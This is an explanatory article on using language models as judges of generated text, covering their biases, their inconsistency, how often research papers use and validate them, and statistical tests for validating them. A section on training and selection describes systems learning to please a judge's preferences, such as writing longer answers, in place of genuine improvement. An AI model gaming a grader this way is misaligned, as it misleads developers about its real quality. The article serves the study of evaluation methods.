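GPT-4 also gave inconsistent scores. When Stureborg and colleagues had it score the same summaries repeatedly, its scores had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.587, lower than the 0.659 between different human experts. Norman and colleagues tested 16 newer judges at temperature zero and found that agreement between repeated runs averaged 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on JudgeBench. But repeatable verdicts can still be wrong. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability in the study, 0.992, and also the strongest order bias.

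Small changes to the instructions can still have large effects. Zarei and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3.1 the option of calling two summaries equal. With the article first, it used the option in only one of 1,200 pairs, but the share of order-dependent verdicts rose from 53.2% to 69.8%.

Changing the model can also change the results in unexpected ways. These figures from Norman and colleagues compare OpenAI models of different generations, with reasoning switched off where a model had it:

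| Judge | Released | Correct on JudgeBench | Order bias on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 66.7% | 4.5 points |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 75.1% | 5.3 points |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 81.2% | 8.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 mini | April 2025 | 73.8% | 5.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | 69.6% | 1.3 points |

The full-size models became more accurate but more biased by order, while the small model became less biased by order but also less accurate. A developer who replaces a judge with its successor therefore needs to repeat the tests on the new model. Norman and colleagues ran all their tests within five weeks, so they couldn't measure whether a provider's silent updates changed a judge that kept the same name.

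### When the judge also trains or selects the system

A biased judge does more damage if developers also use its scores to improve the systems it grades. Liu and colleagues warned in the G-Eval paper that a model learning from a judge that prefers model-written text may learn to satisfy that preference instead of writing better.

The problem can arise even if the judge's errors are random, with no systematic bias. Suppose a system writes ten answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest score. The judge's score $s$ is the answer's true quality $q$ plus an error $e$. If both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best of ten scores averages

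$$1.54 \times \sqrt{2} = 2.18$$

Selection favours answers that the judge overrates. Quality and error contribute equally to the improvement in its scores, so the selected answers are really only 1.09 better than average, half the measured improvement. A second judge with unrelated errors would measure an improvement of 1.09 on average. If its errors had a correlation of 0.5 with the first judge's, it would measure 1.63, so using a different model eliminates the overestimate only if its errors are unrelated to the first's.

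Training can have a similar effect, because the system learns whatever raises the score. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes earlier research in which reward models, which supply the training scores, learned to score longer answers higher even when the extra text didn't help. A chatbot trained on those scores would learn to write longer answers, and a judge with the same bias would rate those answers as better. Translation developers had the same problem when they tuned systems to COMET.

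*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends reserving one model family for evaluation and keeping it out of every system under test. Another option is to let several models vote and leave out any judge related to the system it is grading. Both reduce the risk, but models from different companies can still share a preference, as the results for Markdown show. Human ratings of a sample of the final outputs are a better check, provided nobody used those ratings to tune the system.

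### Panels and open judges

*Replacing Judges with Juries* proposed combining the verdicts of several different models. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and make unrelated errors, their majority is right 78.4% of the time, but this falls to 70% if they all make the same errors. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a test of judges for AI agents, cites the jury paper as evidence that panels reduce the biases of individual judges.

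Newer judges differ enough for a panel to help with some faults. Zarei and colleagues found only fair to moderate agreement between pairs of judges on individual comparisons, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.29 to 0.52 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Soumik's judges differed in their preferences about length, so a vote could partly cancel that bias. But four of the five strongly preferred Markdown, and a majority vote would keep that preference. Soumik also cites research in which judges that worked together amplified some biases.

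Researchers can save a copy of an open judge model, which its owner then can't change or withdraw. One such model, Prometheus 2, was released in 2024 and trained to grade answers with a scoring guide that the user supplies. According to Soumik, it performed competitively with commercial models on this kind of grading. JudgeLM, from 2023, was trained on GPT-4's verdicts. *AgentJudgeBench* reports that JudgeLM's biases, including order bias, resembled those of general models prompted to act as judges, so training on another judge's verdicts doesn't remove them.

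However, specialised training can remove a particular bias. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found length bias in three of the four judges it tested, but not in Skywork, an open judge. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes another approach, which is to reward a judge during training for giving the same correct verdict in both orders of the answers. Whether Prometheus 2 is still competitive is less clear, because the large 2026 comparisons by Norman and colleagues and by Soumik tested only general-purpose models.

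## How research practice changed, and how judges are validated

The faults of LLM judges would matter less if researchers tested each judge against human judgments before relying on it. Two studies published in 2026 measured how common LLM judges have become in research papers and how often researchers check them.

### How many papers use a judge

For *Order in the Evaluation Court*, later retitled *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (natural language generation), Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 14,171 papers from four language-technology conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They analysed the 3,334 papers on the most common text-generation tasks, leaving out areas such as code and mathematics, where a program or an answer key can check the output. LLM judges were rare before 2023, but 46% of the analysed papers from 2025 used one, and 43% used human evaluation.

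Three open language models each answered four yes-or-no questions about every paper, such as whether it used an LLM judge. A fourth model checked the majority answer against the full text. Researchers labelled 110 papers by hand, and the models' final answers matched theirs for 95% of the papers on the use of judges and 90% on the use of human evaluation. With errors of that size, a lead of three percentage points could easily be wrong. It is much safer to say that judges became about as common as human evaluation within three years.

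Dialogue researchers took up model judges more than translation researchers did. In the first version of the study, more than 40% of dialogue papers used a judge in 2025, but only 31 translation papers had used one in all six years. In 2022, the organisers of that year's metrics contest told researchers to stop using BLEU, but most translation papers still reported it in 2025. According to the revised version of the study, the share reporting BLEU fell from 88.6% in 2020 to 61.8% in 2025, when 39.0% reported COMET.

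Checking the judge was much less common than using one. In 2025, 16% of all the papers compared a judge's verdicts with human ones, which is about a third of the papers that used a judge. Over all six years, the figures were:

| Papers that used an LLM judge | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Compared it with human ratings | 254 | 37% |
| Had human ratings but reported no comparison | 179 | 26% |
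| Had no human evaluation | 246 | 36% |

The middle row is the most surprising. In about three quarters of those papers, the judge and the people had rated at least one criterion in common, so the researchers could have compared their ratings with almost no extra work. These counts are rougher than the ones above, because even the human annotators agreed only 76% of the time on whether a paper contained such a comparison.

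Yang and colleagues also read 70 papers by hand to see how well the judges agreed with people. Agreement was moderate for overall quality, but the median correlation for fluency and coherence was around 0.4 or lower. Researchers who checked their judge's agreement with people only on overall quality may therefore have trusted its scores for separate criteria too much.

### Have judges replaced human evaluation?

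Schmidtová, Mahamood and Dušek (2026), in *Never Truly Out of Fashion*, ran a keyword search of 24,291 papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology. They found no decline in human evaluation. Its share of papers had stayed between 34% and 42% every year since 2018, with no significant trend from 2015 to 2025.

What people rate has changed more. Among papers with human evaluation, the share that mentioned faithfulness (whether a text sticks to its source) rose from 1.7% in 2015 to 29.8% in 2025. The share in which raters marked errors in the text rose from 3.7% to 8.0%.

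The two studies disagree widely about how common judges are. Schmidtová and colleagues found 224 papers with a judge in 2025 and more than 650 with human evaluation, while Yang and colleagues found slightly more papers with a judge than with human evaluation. Part of the gap comes from the choice of papers, since more than half of the larger collection is about translation. The keyword search also looked for a model's name followed by a verb such as "evaluates", so it would miss judges described in many other ways. The search found 82.4% of the cases it should have in a sample of 51 hand-labelled papers, and Schmidtová and colleagues describe their counts as a lower bound.

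They agree much more closely on the share of papers that rely on an LLM judge alone. The keyword study found no human evaluation in 38.6% of the papers that used an LLM judge, close to the 36% in the table.

Yang and colleagues tested whether judges displace human evaluators. After adjusting for year, task and conference, they found that papers with a judge were 28% more likely to include human evaluation than papers without one. They conclude that the growing use of judges doesn't mean they are replacing people. The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion, because thorough researchers may do more of every kind of evaluation. Both studies would also still count a team as using human evaluation if it cut its raters from ten to two. In the same analysis by Yang and colleagues, papers from 2025 were 14% less likely to include human evaluation than those from 2020, a drop of borderline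 statistical significance. The keyword study might have missed a small decline, because its data after 2022 leaves out workshops, which tend to use human evaluation less.

### Choosing which systems people will rate

Judges can also help decide which systems people evaluate. The 2025 WMT translation contest attracted a record 36 teams, and the organisers couldn't afford to have people rate every system. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* explains that they used automatic scores to choose about 18 systems per language pair for human evaluation.

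For most languages, the organisers put five scores on a common scale and ranked the systems by their average. Two scores came from GEMBA-ESA, with GPT-4.1 and Command A as the judges and no reference. The other three came from the learned metrics MetricX-24, xCOMET and COMETKiwi. The organisers first took the eight best "constrained" systems, which had to be open models with at most 20 billion parameters, trained on public data. They then filled the other places with the best of the remaining systems. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, nobody had established that the judges or learned metrics worked, so the organisers used only chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words.

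The two kinds of metric sometimes disagreed sharply. These are three of the scores for English to Egyptian Arabic:

| System | Combined rank | GEMBA-ESA with GPT-4.1 | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1st | 75.0 | 0.388 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8th | 84.5 | 0.267 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10th | 84.1 | 0.265 |

GPT-4.1 gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest score of all 37 systems, and its own translations the second highest. The learned metrics lowered both systems' positions in the ranking. Developers may have tuned the higher-ranked systems to such metrics, or the metrics may have failed to detect translations into the wrong kind of Arabic.

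All three systems went on to human rating, so the raters could correct their order. If a good system missed the cut, its automatic rank became its official result, and raters could not correct it. The organisers also note that some teams had used GEMBA-ESA itself to train or tune their systems, so adding LLM judges removes only part of the bias towards tuned systems.

### Why one good result isn't enough

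A researcher might hope to rely on someone else's test of the same judge. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, showed how risky this is. They built JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with more than 70,000 human-rated items, and had 11 models rate the items using the original instructions for human raters where these were available. The table gives Spearman correlations with the human ratings. The last column is an estimate of how well a single human rater matches the combined human ratings:

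| Dataset | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1, 70 billion | Mixtral 8x22B | One human rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated recipes | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| NewsRoom summaries | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| English-German translation, 2020 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Topical-Chat replies | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Persona Chat replies | 0.22 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| SummEval summaries | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.54 | – |

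GPT-4o did better than a single human rater on recipes and far worse on Persona Chat replies. Human raters were about as consistent on both, so task difficulty doesn't explain the difference. GPT-4o was also the worst of the three models on SummEval.

On DICES, a collection of conversations rated for safety, GPT-4o agreed with people less than chance would predict, with a Cohen's kappa of −0.24. Models often refused to answer questions about toxicity and safety, and Bavaresco and colleagues replaced invalid answers with random ones. Random answers would push kappa towards zero, so they can't explain a clearly negative value.

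As with older metrics, the result also depends on whose ratings the judge is compared with. In JUDGE-BENCH, every model agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts, but the two groups had mostly rated different datasets. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared both groups on the same SummEval summaries and found the opposite. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the three experts' ratings and 0.04 with the five crowd workers'.

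The crowd workers agreed with one another, which suggests they weren't careless. On average, one worker's ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with the mean of the other four. Their scores depended partly on the news article and hardly at all on which system had written the summary. The experts' ratings predicted the crowd's no better than the judge's did.

Narayanan doesn't identify the cause. Someone may have attached the crowd's ratings to the wrong summaries of the same article when assembling the dataset. This would preserve the workers' agreement with each other but eliminate almost all their agreement with anyone else.

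### A test for replacing an annotator

Even with a carefully measured correlation, a researcher still has to decide whether 0.6 is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a test with a yes-or-no result. At least three people rate the same 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the judge's ratings or that person's are closer to those of the remaining raters.

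Suppose three people rate a summary's coherence 4, 4 and 2, and the judge rates it 4. If we leave out the person who gave it 2, the judge is closer to the remaining scores, because it matches both and that person is two points away. If we leave out either of the others, that person and the judge tie because they gave the same score.

The test repeats this for every item. Each item counts as 1 if the person was closer, −1 if the judge was closer and 0 for a tie. With $\bar{d}$ for the average of these values, $s$ for their standard deviation and $n$ for the number of items, the test calculates

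$$t = \frac{\bar{d} - \varepsilon}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the fact that people cost more than a model. Calderon and colleagues set it to 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. A clearly negative $t$ means that the judge is no worse than the person by more than the allowance. Here is an invented example with 100 items and three experts:

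| Expert left out | Judge closer | Tie | Expert closer | $\bar{d}$ | $t$ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 66 | 18 | 0.02 | −3.07 | 0.001 |
| B | 15 | 65 | 20 | 0.05 | −2.53 | 0.006 |
| C | 15 | 50 | 35 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.500 |

After a correction for running several tests at once, the judge "wins" against experts A and B but not C. This is enough to pass, since the judge must win against at least half of the experts.

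However, all three experts were closer to their colleagues more often than the judge was. The judge passed only because of the allowance, $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.1, $t$ would be −1.37 for A and −0.84 for B, and the judge wouldn't beat any of the experts. The test gives a judge more leeway when it replaces experts because experts cost more, so it measures value for money as well as quality. This seems odd, since researchers usually pay for experts because they need accurate ratings.

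Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. With a plain prompt, no model passed on SummEval or MT-Bench, the two datasets that had done most to establish LLM judges. When the prompt included four rated examples, two models passed on SummEval. The MT-Bench result may reflect the data as much as the judges, because only about two experts had rated each item, so leaving one out usually left a single person to compare with.

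### A newer test, and how often judges pass it

This test doesn't work on many datasets because different people rated different items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that restriction. It draws three human ratings for each item, replaces one with the judge's and measures how much the agreement changes. By default, disagreement may grow by at most a tenth. If the human ratings have a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so alpha may fall by at most 0.04. The test repeats the calculation on many random samples of the items, and the judge passes if the fall stays within the limit in at least 95% of them.

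Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. When asked to reason before answering, the models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations (35%). The share rises to 47% if each model uses the best of up to five prompting methods for each dataset, but choosing the prompt on the test items also gives a model extra chances to pass by luck. On SummEval, where human alpha was 0.60, Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.65, and GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.54, too large a drop to pass. On a dataset about loneliness, people agreed almost perfectly, with an alpha of 0.90, and no model kept it above 0.61.

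One image dataset has known correct labels, so it offers a rare check on the test itself. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average human, eight passed the test, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

A pass means little if the human annotators hardly agree with each other. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once the annotators' alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. About 100 items are often enough, so it is hard to justify skipping validation because of cost.

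### How much human rating is still needed?

These tests support a fairly strong case for having models do most of the rating. In 49 of the 71 passes, agreement was higher with the judge than with people alone. Omar and colleagues suggest that in such cases the judge is better than another annotator from the same pool. Some developers already have people rate one sample to validate the judge, then use the judge to rate everything else. *Hy-MT3* checked its judge against the human ratings from the 2026 WMT contest, then used it throughout as the main measure of translation quality.

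One objection is that higher agreement isn't always an improvement. If a third of readers find a joke offensive, a judge that always sides with the majority makes the ratings look more consistent by hiding the minority's view. For studies of such disagreements, Omar and colleagues offer a version of the test that also fails judges that raise agreement too much.

In *NLG Evaluation 2025 vs 2015*, Ehud Reiter recalls a senior researcher who agreed that the old metrics didn't mean much but used them anyway because they made it easier to publish papers and win grants. Reiter considers LLM judges much better than BLEU and writes that careful use often gives them "some predictive power about real-world utility". He is equally positive about human evaluation in which experts mark the mistakes in a text, and considers this far better than asking crowd workers for ratings.

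Reiter is disappointed that researchers still rarely repeat each other's experiments or measure what a system does for its users. He also suspects that the large AI companies promote evaluations that make their own models look good. Testing whether a judge agrees with people cannot provide the missing evidence about real use. A judge and a panel of doctors might both prefer the same summary of a patient's record, but this would not show that doctors who use such summaries make fewer mistakes. Finding that out would take a trial with doctors at work, even if the judge imitated the panel perfectly.
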